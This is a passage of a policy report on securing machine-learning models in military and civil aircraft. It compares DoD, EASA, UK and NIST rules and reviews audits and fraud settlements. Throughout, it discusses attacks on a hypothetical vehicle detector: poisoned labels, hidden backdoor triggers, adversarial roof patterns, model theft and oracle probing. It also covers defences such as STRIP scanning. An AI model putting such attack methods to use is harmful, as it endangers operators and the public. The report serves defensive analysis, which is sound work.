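5. **Authorise the system on the aircraft.** The model's evidence goes into the security package for the onboard computer. An assessor reviews the package, and the authorising official approves the system, refuses it or approves it with conditions. Any flaw that remains goes into a plan with actions and dates.
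6. **Keep checking.** The security team reviews the controls at least once a year and scans the system whenever it receives a new model. An official who decides not to monitor an AI system has to justify the exception in writing.
7. **Dispose of it safely.** When the detector leaves service, the programme destroys the weights, test results and related software as well as the data. For copies in the cloud, it destroys the encryption keys.

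Binding DoD policy requires the authorisations, the assessment of the model and the yearly review. The programme largely chooses its own AI-specific controls, based on which of the guide's suggestions it considers appropriate and feasible.

### Who does what, and against which threats

The guide divides the work among data engineers, AI developers, cybersecurity teams, privacy officers, lawyers, data and system owners, and users. Data engineers acquire and prepare the data, and its owners decide who may see it. The cybersecurity team protects the data against poisoning, mainly through access controls and encryption. But the dishonest worker at the labelling firm has legitimate access, and the guide does not specifically assign anyone to check that the labels are correct. A programme would do well to assign this check, probably to data engineers who know what the vehicles look like.

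The guide lists four threats for the development stage, 23 for a system in use and three for monitoring. It describes poisoning as adding new data, changing existing data or labels, or altering the learning process itself. The last of these would include a cloud host tampering with the training code.

The guide lists its controls in tables for each stage, with separate columns for the hosting infrastructure and the model. The model-specific controls were the most significant addition in Version 2. The guide doesn't pair each control with a single threat, so the matches between controls and threats below are only one way a programme might apply the controls.

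| Threat | Some of the suggested controls | Possible use in the surveillance-aircraft programme |
|---|---|---|
| a compromised supplier | provenance records, supplier reviews, agreements to notify the customer | the labelling firm must tell the prime about any breach |
| poisoned data or altered training | integrity checks, audit logs, approval of changes by two people | no engineer can change the labels alone |
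| theft of training data to build a substitute model | encryption, minimum access, "tainting" | a few marked images in the archive, which would reveal a leak if they turned up elsewhere |
| deceptive inputs in flight | input validation, monitoring | a warning when the colour and thermal cameras disagree about a vehicle |
| decoy data that swamps the monitoring | trend analysis, continuous monitoring | an alert when detections suddenly rise tenfold |
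| an old model with a known flaw | removal of superseded software | the onboard computer deletes last year's detector after an update |

Tainting doesn't prevent copying, and a thief who never publishes the images won't trigger it, but it gives the programme some chance of learning about a leak.

The guide also recommends keeping earlier configurations so that engineers can return to one that worked. This seems to conflict with removing superseded software. A sensible compromise is to keep old models in a secure store on the ground and delete them from the aircraft.

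The guide is weakest on how much evidence is enough. It says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" and leaves the standard to discussions between the programme and its authorising official. It recommends AI scanning tools from a DoD portal but sets no error rates for them. The official could therefore receive a complete package for the detector, with every test passed and every identified flaw fixed, and still approve a model that contains a backdoor.

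This flexibility lets a team that builds a small detector concentrate on images and labels, and the depot's team on hidden instructions in documents. It also lets a second service that buys the same aircraft reuse the first service's evidence instead of repeating every test, provided it checks that the evidence suits its own missions. Reuse would be easier if both services had asked for the same evidence.

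### Draft controls from NIST and a civilian purchasing clause

NIST has been drafting control overlays for AI since August 2025, and the drafts are not binding. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system by adding some controls, dropping others and explaining how to apply the rest. One proposed overlay, for organisations that use and fine-tune predictive AI, would suit the detector, and another, for generative AI, would suit the depot's language model. DoD's control sets come from the same catalogue, so programmes could adopt the finished overlays with few changes, and section 1513 already directs DoD to draw on NIST's work.

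The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, has its own clause on language models. The clause binds a supplier only if it is in that supplier's contract, so it could matter to a depot that orders a language model through a GSA contract. It would not affect the detector, which isn't a language model and which the programme office buys under a DoD contract.

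### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

The House and Senate have separate versions of the next authorisation act, and Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that work on a negotiated text is still under way. The provisions below come from a House subcommittee's draft of May 2026, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Negotiators may change or drop any of them.

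The draft would create a central DoD programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include near misses and cases where an AI system caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, or performed much worse in realistic conditions. An official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. In department-wide cases, DoD would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before anyone continued to use the system.

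If the prime discovered the 100 false labels today, news of the problem might stay within the surveillance-aircraft programme, even if the same labelling firm had worked for four others. Under the draft, the official could treat the problem as a department-wide vulnerability and alert the other four programmes, which would be a substantial improvement. The draft would also start to produce the missing figures on AI failures, because DoD would send Congress yearly unclassified reports with the number of incidents, though it could put details in a classified annex.

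The draft has two weaknesses. It defines an incident by what the AI system does, so the theft of a detector that keeps working normally would not clearly count. The existing 72-hour rule would cover a theft from a contractor's network, but not one from a government aircraft or hangar. The draft also lets employees of contractors and subcontractors report problems in good faith, but it protects them only from retaliation by DoD, so a worker at the labelling firm who reported a colleague would need some other protection against retaliation by the firm.

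A separate provision would speed up the adoption of commercial models. DoD would aim to run new AI systems on its shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, after security reviews that include adversarial testing and a supply chain check. The framework for doing this would have to fit with the policy and framework required by sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act. The provision covers platforms that serve many parts of DoD, so the depot's language model might qualify but the aircraft's detector would not.

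Thirty days is a short time to review the security of a model with hundreds of billions of weights. The reviewers could realistically check the file format, the supplier, the hosting and the model's response to known attacks. They could not rule out a well-hidden backdoor, and judging by TrojAI's results, six months probably wouldn't be enough time to do so either.

The draft would also give DoD a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. The extended policy would probably cover a detector whose results help to select targets. It would have to include procedures for quickly returning a system to service after a significant change to its model or data. These procedures are directly relevant to the retrained detectors that can now enter service under an aircraft's original authorisation.

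### Uniform rules or local judgement

One argument for uniform rules is that a poorly secured programme can put others at risk. Each DoD organisation can currently set its own tolerance for risk, so two services could buy the same detector and check it very differently. If they shared training data or a supplier, an attacker could get in through the less careful service. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the measures under sections 1512 and 1513 could help DoD prepare for threats from outsiders and insiders.

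Suppliers could also benefit. A labelling firm with five defence customers may currently receive five different security questionnaires. A prime contractor also has little power to make a large cloud host accept terms written for a single programme, but the host may accept a standard DoD clause to keep its other defence business.

Delay is a serious objection for commercial language models. If approval takes six months, the supplier may have replaced the model before DoD permits its use. Delay matters less for the detector, since the programme decides when to update it and already has to test each version. Cost matters most to small firms such as the labelling firm, which would have to pay for new AI controls on top of its CUI protection.

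The most convincing worry is that standards will be set too early. In 2025 the NSA advised outnumbering poisoned examples with clean data, but experiments by Souly and colleagues undercut that advice within months. If DoD had written the advice into a contract clause, suppliers might still be paying for extra data. DoD still uses an outdated revision of NIST's CUI requirements, which suggests that a mistake in a clause could take a long time to fix. A compulsory backdoor scan could also do harm, because nearly all its alarms would be false at the error rates in the earlier example.

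These examples are reasons not to mandate detection methods or untested remedies, but they don't weaken the case for requiring hashes, signatures, file formats that can't run code, records of who labelled what, or a duty to warn customers about a breach. Engineers have used most of these for years in ordinary software, and their costs are fairly predictable. DoD could require them now and leave backdoor scanning to each programme's judgement until the scanners improve. Section 1513 permits DoD to start narrowly in this way, but the clause would need to cover subcontractors, because the prime contractor in this example neither labels the images nor owns the machines used to train the model.

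## What aviation authorities and allied defence ministries require

Civil aviation authorities focus on what could make an aircraft unsafe, while DoD's supplier rules focus on who may see information, so a tampered model concerns the aviation authorities far more than a stolen one. These authorities mostly don't regulate military aircraft, and the EU's basic aviation law excludes aircraft on military service. Their methods still matter to defence programmes, because military authorities borrow them and many companies build for both markets.

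Suppose the company that makes the surveillance aircraft's detector adapts it for an airliner. The new version uses a nose camera to look for vehicles on the runway and warns the pilots, who decide whether to land.

### How certification treats deliberate interference

Aircraft safety engineers have traditionally dealt with parts that break at random. On a large aeroplane, a failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can reach such figures by duplicating equipment. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

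This calculation does not hold against an attacker. If both channels use detectors trained on the same poisoned images, both may miss the same truck when the attacker chooses.

Regulators therefore have a separate process for what they call intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, publish it jointly as DO-326A/ED-202A. A companion standard, DO-356A/ED-203A, sets out the methods, and DO-355/ED-204 covers aircraft already in service.

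The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used to write special conditions on security for each aircraft type. In 2020 it published a general requirement, CS-25.1319, under which aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers must identify, assess and mitigate security risks, according to *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process* (2024). Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020), manufacturers may comply by following the joint standards or propose another method.

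For the runway warning system, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes a Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, which Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, describes as the first of seven steps in DO-326A.
2. Engineers set the scope. They list what needs protection, such as the weights, the configuration files and the connection for loading updates. They also state their assumptions about the outside world, for example that the airline guards its maintenance laptops.
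3. They trace the paths an attacker could take and the threat conditions at the end of them. A threat condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it that an attacker could bring about. Here it could be a missing warning, or a false one that makes the pilots abandon a landing.
4. They rate each threat condition on the scale used for ordinary failures, which runs from no safety effect to catastrophic. A missing warning might rate as "major" if the pilots and air traffic controllers are also watching the runway.
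5. They judge how hard the attack would be, given the existing protections. Nobody can calculate the probability that someone will decide to attack, so difficulty takes its place.
6. They combine severity and difficulty and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and repeat the assessment until it is.
7. They verify the protections through analysis, inspections, reviews and robustness tests. When necessary, specialists also attack the system as an adversary would.
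8. They write instructions for keeping the system secure in service, including how the airline should manage its cryptographic keys.

The acceptable level of risk depends on the aircraft. In EASA's example, a threat with a major safety effect might be unacceptable on a large aeroplane but acceptable on a large helicopter.

After the aircraft enters service, airlines should report security events to the manufacturer, which has to consider whether an attack caused any malfunction they report. The manufacturer should also reassess the design when a new kind of threat appears, and warn airlines and the authority if the risk has become unacceptable.

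### Where the process fits AI badly

The process would catch some of the tampering described in earlier sections, since an altered configuration file and a swapped model on a maintenance laptop are both obvious attack paths. Other attacks fit less well. DO-326A's definition of interference excludes physical attacks, and it is unclear whether a pattern printed on a truck's roof counts as one. Nobody has touched the aircraft's electronics, but the pattern works only by feeding them a deceptive input.

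Theft is mostly outside the scope of DO-356, which, according to GlobalSpec's summary, excludes aspects of information security that don't affect the airworthiness security of the design. A detector works just as well after someone copies it, so the theft matters to airworthiness security only if it helps someone attack an aircraft later.

At least two allied militaries have taken up the DO-326A process. Australia's design requirements for defence aircraft accept ED-202A/DO-326A as a way to comply (DASA's *Section 2 Chapter 12*), and the process also appears in the Italian Ministry of Defence's *AER(EP).DT-2020-026* (2020).

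But an airworthiness assessment could miss the most serious threat to the surveillance aircraft's detector, a backdoor that hides missile launchers from the operators. The aircraft would still fly safely, so engineers could correctly record that the backdoor has no safety effect. A defence ministry has to assess harm to the mission separately.

### Part-IS and the companies behind the aircraft

Someone could tamper with training images on a manufacturer's server long before there is a design to certify. Two EU regulations, which the industry calls Part-IS, apply to the companies themselves and require them to have an information security management system (Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*). This is an organised way to find risks, assign responsibility for them, respond to incidents and check that the protections work.

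| Application date | Organisations |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | design and production organisations, airport operators, companies that manage aircraft parking areas |
| 22 February 2026 | airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic service providers, training organisations and several others |

These dates come from two posts on EASA's cybersecurity forum, Papageorgiou's *Part-IS applicability begins* (2025) and *Part-IS is now fully applicable* (2026). The authorities that oversee these companies must also comply. According to EASA's *FAQ n.139292*, their own duties began only on the later date, but national authorities had to enforce the first regulation during the four months in between.

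As a design organisation, the maker of the runway warning system would have to examine its training pipeline for risks. The labelling firm and the cloud host probably hold no aviation approval, so Part-IS does not bind them directly. The manufacturer has to manage the risks they pose through its contracts with them. DoD depends on prime contractors in a similar way, but Part-IS covers information security risks "with a potential impact on aviation safety", according to the title of the implementing regulation in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Information Security* (2024). It therefore covers altered labels, even if the images are public and have no intelligence value.

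Part-IS is a general rule, and a company could set up a good management system without anyone thinking to check the labels.

### EASA's guidance for machine learning

EASA has been developing its approach to AI in a series of concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it would cover the runway warning system. Issue 02 applies AMC 20-42 to machine learning and adds three security objectives. The applicant should identify the risks that machine learning introduces for the system and its datasets, document how it will reduce them, and verify that its measures work.

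EASA suggests considering poisoning, evasion and "oracle" attacks under the first objective. In an oracle attack, someone sends a model carefully chosen inputs and studies its outputs. EASA warns that this can lead to more than a loss of intellectual property, because what the attacker learns can help in designing a more harmful attack. Model extraction is therefore still relevant to a safety assessment, at least as a step towards such an attack.

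As an example of verification, EASA mentions a technique called STRIP. It blends a picture with many others and records the model's answer to each blend. An ordinary picture produces varying answers. If the picture contains a trigger, the attacker's answer tends to persist. The usual measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With ten classes, a model that is completely unsure scores 3.32 bits. A model that is 99% sure of one class, with the rest spread evenly, scores about 0.11. A low average over all the blends is suspicious.

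EASA suggests using STRIP to check a model for poisoning before it enters service. This seems too early, because STRIP needs an image containing the trigger, and testers don't have one at that stage. It would make more sense as a filter on the aircraft, where an attacker has to show the trigger to the camera to activate the backdoor. STRIP is also designed for models that assign each image to one class, so it would need adapting to catch a backdoor that makes a model miss a truck.

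EASA also warns applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. This is good advice for accidental errors, but two versions that share a backdoor could pass the check. For example, two detectors might make different mistakes on ordinary images and still both miss a truck that carries the backdoor's trigger.

EASA acknowledges that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, so an AI system's initial protection may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It wants systems designed to fail "safely and securely" under unforeseen attacks.

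### Drafts still on the way to becoming rules

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Rulemaking began with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA wants to create one general framework for trustworthy AI and then attach it to the rules for each part of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would attach the framework to those rules in 2026. EASA (2026) did not list a second proposal among the recent work it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September.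 Until EASA completes this second stage, the framework has no connection to the rules for certifying aircraft.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said organisations would have to trace their data, control its quality and keep training, validation and test sets independent. Independence could help against poisoning if a different firm labels the test set, because a dishonest worker at the firm that labelled the training set couldn't falsify the test labels to match. It doesn't help against a backdoor if the test set never contains the trigger.

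The September paper's treatment of software tools could matter more. If an approved organisation uses an AI tool and people fully and independently verify its output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If the organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants the tool qualified in proportion to the risk. Many labelling firms use software to draw the first box around each vehicle. Under this approach, the manufacturer would have to either pay people to check every box or prove that the software is reliable.

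The engineering detail should come from ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard by SAE International and EUROCAE that will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE opened the draft for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)). That month the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a target of 31 December 2026. Manufacturers will also need an authority to accept the published standard, as EASA accepted ED-202A through AMC 20-42.

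A manufacturer that wants approval sooner can ask for a special condition, a requirement written for one project. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation document *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* proposes such a condition and borrows from EASA's framework. The document describes the existing specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its position on AI in a 2024 roadmap, which imposes no requirements. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA prefers to start with low-risk uses and build on its existing certification methods. It has long addressed deliberate interference, not only with AI, through special conditions for individual aircraft types, and in August 2024 it proposed a general rule similar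 to Europe's.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the surveillance aircraft's detector is outside the Act. If the company sold the same model to a police force for ordinary law enforcement, the exemption would not cover that use.

Most of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to AI in certified civil aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's 2025 proposal responds to those requirements.

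One of them covers cybersecurity, and a draft European standard, iTeh's *prEN 18282*, gives the details. It covers poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Including pretrained components is useful because they include the base model that an engineer downloads from a public host. The standard is also meant to give objective criteria for judging whether a protection is adequate, which DoD's guide leaves to discussion. However, nobody can set a good pass mark for finding backdoors until the detection methods improve.

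### The UK Ministry of Defence

The UK Ministry of Defence has separate documents for its own staff and its suppliers. JSP 936, its AI directive, dates from November 2024 and binds the ministry's teams. They must name senior people responsible for AI, assess the risks of each system, and address safety and security throughout the system's life. The directive affects suppliers indirectly, when a team puts a requirement into their contract or asks them for evidence.

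The main document for suppliers to the UK Ministry of Defence is Defence Standard 05-138. The ministry rates the cyber risk of each contract from 0 to 3, and the standard lists the controls for each level. A standard contract condition requires the supplier to comply and to pass the duty on to its subcontractors, so a British data-labelling firm could receive its own rating.

In 2025 the ministry and IASME, a certification company, launched Defence Cyber Certification, under which outside assessors check a company against the standard. A company can show the same certificate to all its defence customers. The UK was expanding independent checks shortly before DoD suspended its own. Like CMMC, the scheme tests general cybersecurity and is unlikely to catch false labels.

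The UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security, published in January 2025, comes closer to the problem. It contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal. Developers should:

- document where their public training data came from and how they obtained it, since poisoning may come to light only after training;
- release hashes of the model components they share;
- justify any use of a poorly documented model;
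- test a model's security before releasing it.

The code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. A standard is easier to cite in a contract than a government code, but it binds a defence supplier only if the supplier's contract cites it. The ministry could write the standard into the prime contractor's contract now and require the prime to include it in the labelling firm's contract.

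In 2021, NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI. These are commitments by its member governments and contain no specific requirements for suppliers to implement.

| Rules | Who must act | What is protected | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD supplier clause and CMMC | contractors and subcontractors with programme data | mainly the confidentiality of that data | mostly the supplier itself since July 2026 |
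| DoD system authorisation | the system's owner | the system and its data | the authorising official |
| EU aircraft certification | the manufacturer | the safety of the aircraft | EASA |
| Part-IS | approved aviation organisations | information and systems that affect safety | EASA or the national authority |
| UK Defence Standard 05-138 | suppliers and subcontractors | ministry data and the supplier's own systems | the ministry, or an outside assessor for a certificate |
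| UK JSP 936 | the ministry's teams | safe, secure and responsible use of AI | senior officials in the ministry |

### Frozen models and urgent fixes

EASA told Halldale that it does not permit models in certified environments to keep learning during operation. Engineers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a controlled, documented change, so the test results always apply to the exact file on the aircraft. Using a fixed version also has a security benefit, since keeping to an older, recorded version protected users from the LiteLLM and Ultralytics attacks.

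Freezing a model becomes a problem when someone finds a weakness in it. For example, a researcher might publish a pattern that hides vehicles from the runway detector. In ordinary software, a programmer might fix a flaw by changing 20 lines, show which functions depend on them and retest only those. But retraining the detector changes nearly all of its 50 million weights, so no one can say in advance which of its abilities will stay the same.

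The manufacturer then has to repeat most of the tests. To show with 95% confidence that the new detector misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 1,000, the detector would have to find every vehicle in about 3,000 varied pictures, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. The engineers can't keep reusing those pictures, because once they have used the results to choose between versions, the chosen version's score on them will be too high. If retraining takes a week, testing and approval two months, and installing the update across the fleet another month, the published pattern works for more than three months, whereas a security team would normally want a serious flaw fixed within days.

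The quickest fix is to switch the detector off. Pilots can land without the runway warning, so an airline could do this on the same day, though it would lose whatever safety the system added. Switching the detector off is much less attractive on a surveillance aircraft in wartime, because an adversary could publish a pattern specifically to make that happen.

Manufacturers can also keep the model separate from the software around it, so that they could patch the operating system or the signature check without retraining. To show that the patch did not affect the detector, they could run several thousand stored pictures through it before and after the patch and confirm that every output is identical. This works for flaws in the surrounding software, which Smith and Ingram considered the more practical target, but not for a weakness in the weights.

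For models that need retraining, the manufacturer could agree on a procedure with the authority in advance, including the sources of new images, the tests and the pass marks. The authority would still approve each change, but it would have much less to settle each time. The DoD goes further and often allows a new model to enter service under the aircraft's original authorisation. The UK code is stricter and recommends treating a major update as a new version, with new security tests.

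Whether slow or fast approval is safer depends on the attack. Slow approval gives an attacker who has a pattern that deceives the model more time to use it. Fast approval helps an attacker inside the training pipeline, such as a dishonest labeller, who gets another chance to corrupt the data with each retraining while reviewers have less time to notice.

Engineers can avoid part of this conflict on the surveillance aircraft. Its detector only marks vehicles for the operators, so it can run on a computer that receives the camera's images but cannot send anything to the flight controls. The airworthiness authority then has little reason to examine each new model, and the programme can update the detector as fast as it can test new versions. However, only the programme's own tests and signatures would stop a poisoned update from reaching the aircraft.

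## Audits, inspections and fraud settlements: whether suppliers comply

Most DoD suppliers currently assess their own security, so the best evidence of whether they follow the rules comes from outsiders. Government auditors have read contracts and inspected networks, DoD's own testers have tried to hack weapons, and the Department of Justice has pursued companies that lied about their protections. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary computer security rather than AI.

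### Tests of weapon systems

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on reports on weapon systems that DoD teams tried to break into between 2012 and 2017, and on interviews with officials from nine large programmes. Nearly every major programme that underwent operational testing in those years had weaknesses that an attacker could have used to disrupt its mission.

The testers mostly used simple methods. A two-person team got into a system within an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords on the internet that nobody had changed. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, about 2,000 times the size of the surveillance aircraft's compressed detector.

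Operators often failed to notice the testers. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another rebooted the system, and the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test, the intrusion alarm detected the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red.

Programmes didn't always fix the flaws that assessments found. One had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and testers used the same weaknesses to take control. Officials attributed the lack of fixes to contractor error.

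Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than a real adversary would. The test organisations and the NSA replied that adversaries don't face the same limits on time and money. Their reply seems right, since one team had only 41 hours with the system, while a determined state could spend years on it. In another test, the testers weren't allowed to target the contractor's corporate network, even though the system used it. Excluding such networks is a serious gap for an AI programme, because the images, labels and weights are kept on them much of the time.

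GAO picked the nine programmes to represent different services and kinds of weapon, so its findings don't give a failure rate for all weapons. The findings are also old, and the programmes had the chance to fix the flaws before the weapons entered service.

### Recent audits of weapons and AI purchases

GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of DoD's costliest programmes, partly through a questionnaire. It looks at when programmes test their security, but not at what the tests find. Among 19 programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years, only four had completed or planned the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next stage, compared with three of 12 the year before. Cybersecurity tests for the B-52 bomber's engine and radar upgrades are scheduled for after production starts, when there is less time and money to fix what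 the tests find.

Programme offices reported these figures about their own work, and the timing was recommended rather than required. Staff shortages may make matters worse. One office lost 38% of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them, which leaves fewer people to read a supplier's test results.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four agencies, based on 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and 2025 and interviews with the officials responsible. Four of the purchases were DoD's, including Maven, which searches imagery for potential targets, much like the surveillance aircraft's detector. Maven's officials said their early contracts lacked the AI requirements they needed to hold vendors to account. They added performance requirements to later contracts.

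Testing was a problem at every agency that GAO consulted, and NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that DoD lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI. An auditor would have had little to check in those early Maven contracts, because a supplier can't breach terms that aren't in its contract.

### Contractors' networks

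DoD's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has looked more directly at suppliers. Its 2023 report, *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information*, lists 24 recommendations from earlier audits that were still open. Among the most common weaknesses was failure to enforce multifactor login, which at the labelling firm would let someone with a stolen password log in and change labels.

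The US Department of Defense Inspector General's report on common mistakes in protecting controlled unclassified information draws on five audits between 2018 and 2023 and five fraud investigations that the office had supported since 2022 (National Law Review, *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI*, 2024). One of the office's audits examined nine contractors in depth and found that they tracked threats inconsistently and did not always deal with weaknesses in their networks (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Vulnerable Systems*).

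Simple counts, such as the ten out of ten research contractors that broke the NIST rules in the 2022 review, can make suppliers look worse than they are. Suppose a careful company has a 98% chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements, and the chances are independent. The probability that it meets all of them is

0.98^110 ≈ 11%.

Nearly nine in ten such companies would fail an audit in which any lapse counted as a failure. The seriousness of the lapses matters much more, and DoD's scoring method is meant to measure it.

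### How the compliance score works

Every company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement in NIST SP 800-171 that it doesn't meet.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | What failing one could do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | let an attacker exploit the network significantly or take CUI |
| 3 | 14 | harm security in a specific, confined way |
| 1 | 51 | harm security in a limited or indirect way |

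The remaining requirement is the system security plan. It carries no points, because an assessor can't score a company that has no plan. A company that has a plan but meets nothing else scores

110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203.

Multifactor login and encryption are each worth five points, but a company that has partly met either requirement loses only three. The labelling firm would lose five points if it had no multifactor login, three if it encrypted its files with software the government hadn't validated, and one if it let visitors walk around unescorted. With all three failings it would score 101, which looks good even though anyone with a stolen password could get in.

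MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, may have the widest known gap between a claimed score and an assessed one. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct its entry in DoD's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

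A score of 104 means losing six points, perhaps for two moderate failures. A score of −142 means losing 252 of a possible 313, which would take at least 56 failures even if the company had failed the most heavily weighted requirements first. MORSECORP also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside company to host its email without ensuring the host met DoD's security conditions. Until January 2021, the month it reported its score, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems.

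MORSECORP admitted these facts as part of the settlement, which makes them firmer evidence than the allegations in most settlements. The admissions don't explain how the company arrived at its score of 104, and the Department of Justice's announcement doesn't mention any theft of data.

### How a wrong score becomes fraud

A wrong score isn't a crime in itself. The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly billing the government falsely. The argument runs as follows:

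1. **The contract ties payment to security.** Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations*, describe MORSECORP's payments as conditioned in part on its compliance.
2. **The company sends an invoice while it is breaking the rules.** The invoice may be accurate about the work done. It can still be false if it implies that the company met conditions it had not met.
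3. **The company knew.** Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but an honest mistake isn't enough.
4. **The falsehood mattered to payment.** This is often the hardest part to prove. A contractor can argue that the government knew about the problem and kept paying, so it can't have cared very much.

A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. The loss is hard to calculate when an insecure company delivered software that works. The penalties are easier to calculate, and for a small firm they can be larger than the damages. If the labelling firm sent ten false invoices totalling $50,000 and a court treated the whole sum as lost, the tripled damages would be $150,000 and the penalties could add as much as $280,000.

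Employees often start these cases. A private person can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of any recovery, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the law firm that represented the whistleblower against MORSECORP. That whistleblower was the company's head of security, who filed in January 2023, six months after the consultant's warning. The complaint, as quoted in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5% of the $4.6 million settlement. The reward gives whistleblowers a motive to exaggerate, but few people are better placed than a head of security to know a company's actual score.

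Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. A company that hires an honest consultant creates written evidence against itself that a company that never checks would not have. The rule on deliberate ignorance is supposed to remove that advantage, but deliberate ignorance is harder to prove than a failure to act on a report.

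Large aerospace companies have settled too. The government alleged that Raytheon had worked on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts between 2015 and 2021 using an internal network that lacked required protections and a security plan. In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent company RTX and Nightwing, which had since bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The companies did not admit liability, so their settlement is weaker evidence of what happened than MORSECORP's.

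MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth over cybersecurity under a Department of Justice initiative that began in 2021, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest by then were for about $11 million each, less than the $13 million that the two ILC companies later paid. Nine settlements in more than three years is very few when tens of thousands of companies hold CUI. A supplier that overstates its score is probably more likely to be reported by an employee than visited by a government assessor.

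### A warning about an Army prototype

The public rarely sees an authorising official's doubts about a system, but a memo raising such doubts about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) reached the press in 2025. NGC2 is an Army system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners.

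On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the authorising official for the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. It also hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

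Counts like these often include flaws that an attacker couldn't reach, so the 200 flaws are better evidence of unfinished work than of danger. The missing access limits and logs are more worrying because, in a training pipeline with the same faults, any user could change a label and investigators would have no record of who did it.

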